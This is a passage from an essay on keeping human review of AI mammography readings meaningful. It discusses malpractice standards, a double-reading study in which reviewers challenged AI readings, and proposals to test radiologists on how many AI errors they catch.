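Malpractice law may be poorly suited to preventing this, because it judges doctors against their peers. If most radiologists no longer notice a certain kind of faint tumour, one who misses it along with the AI has arguably met the standard. A court could still find the whole profession careless, as Judge Hand did with the tugboat owners, but someone would first have to show that a competent radiologist could have seen the tumour. Froomkin and colleagues would let courts work out what "meaningful" review requires, but courts see only the cases in which a patient discovers the harm and sues.

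Reviewers sometimes scrutinise AI output closely. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists reviewed first readings of mammograms from 220 women. Some first readings came from an AI and some from other radiologists. The odds of the reviewers overturning a wrong reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Because 95 of the women had cancer, the reviewers had far more reason to stay alert than in ordinary screening. But the result does suggest that doctors can be sceptical of AI when they still have the skill to question it.

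The best answer to the objection is to test reviewers on the task the law gives them. A rule could count review as meaningful only if the doctor had recently caught a set share of AI errors in cases with known answers, and had enough time for each scan. Existing rules, including the EU's AI Act, mostly don't go this far. American rules require radiologists who read mammograms to interpret at least 960 every two years, which measures how many they read rather than how well. PERFORMS shows that a national programme can test every reader's accuracy, and similar test sets could include tumours that an AI had missed.

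Regulators would have to choose a pass mark for a compulsory test, and a high one could leave hospitals short of reviewers. Doctors might also resist the test if a patient's lawyer could use a poor score against them in court. Regulators could reduce that resistance by keeping individual scores confidential, requiring extra practice after a poor result, and suspending doctors from reviewing only if they didn't improve.
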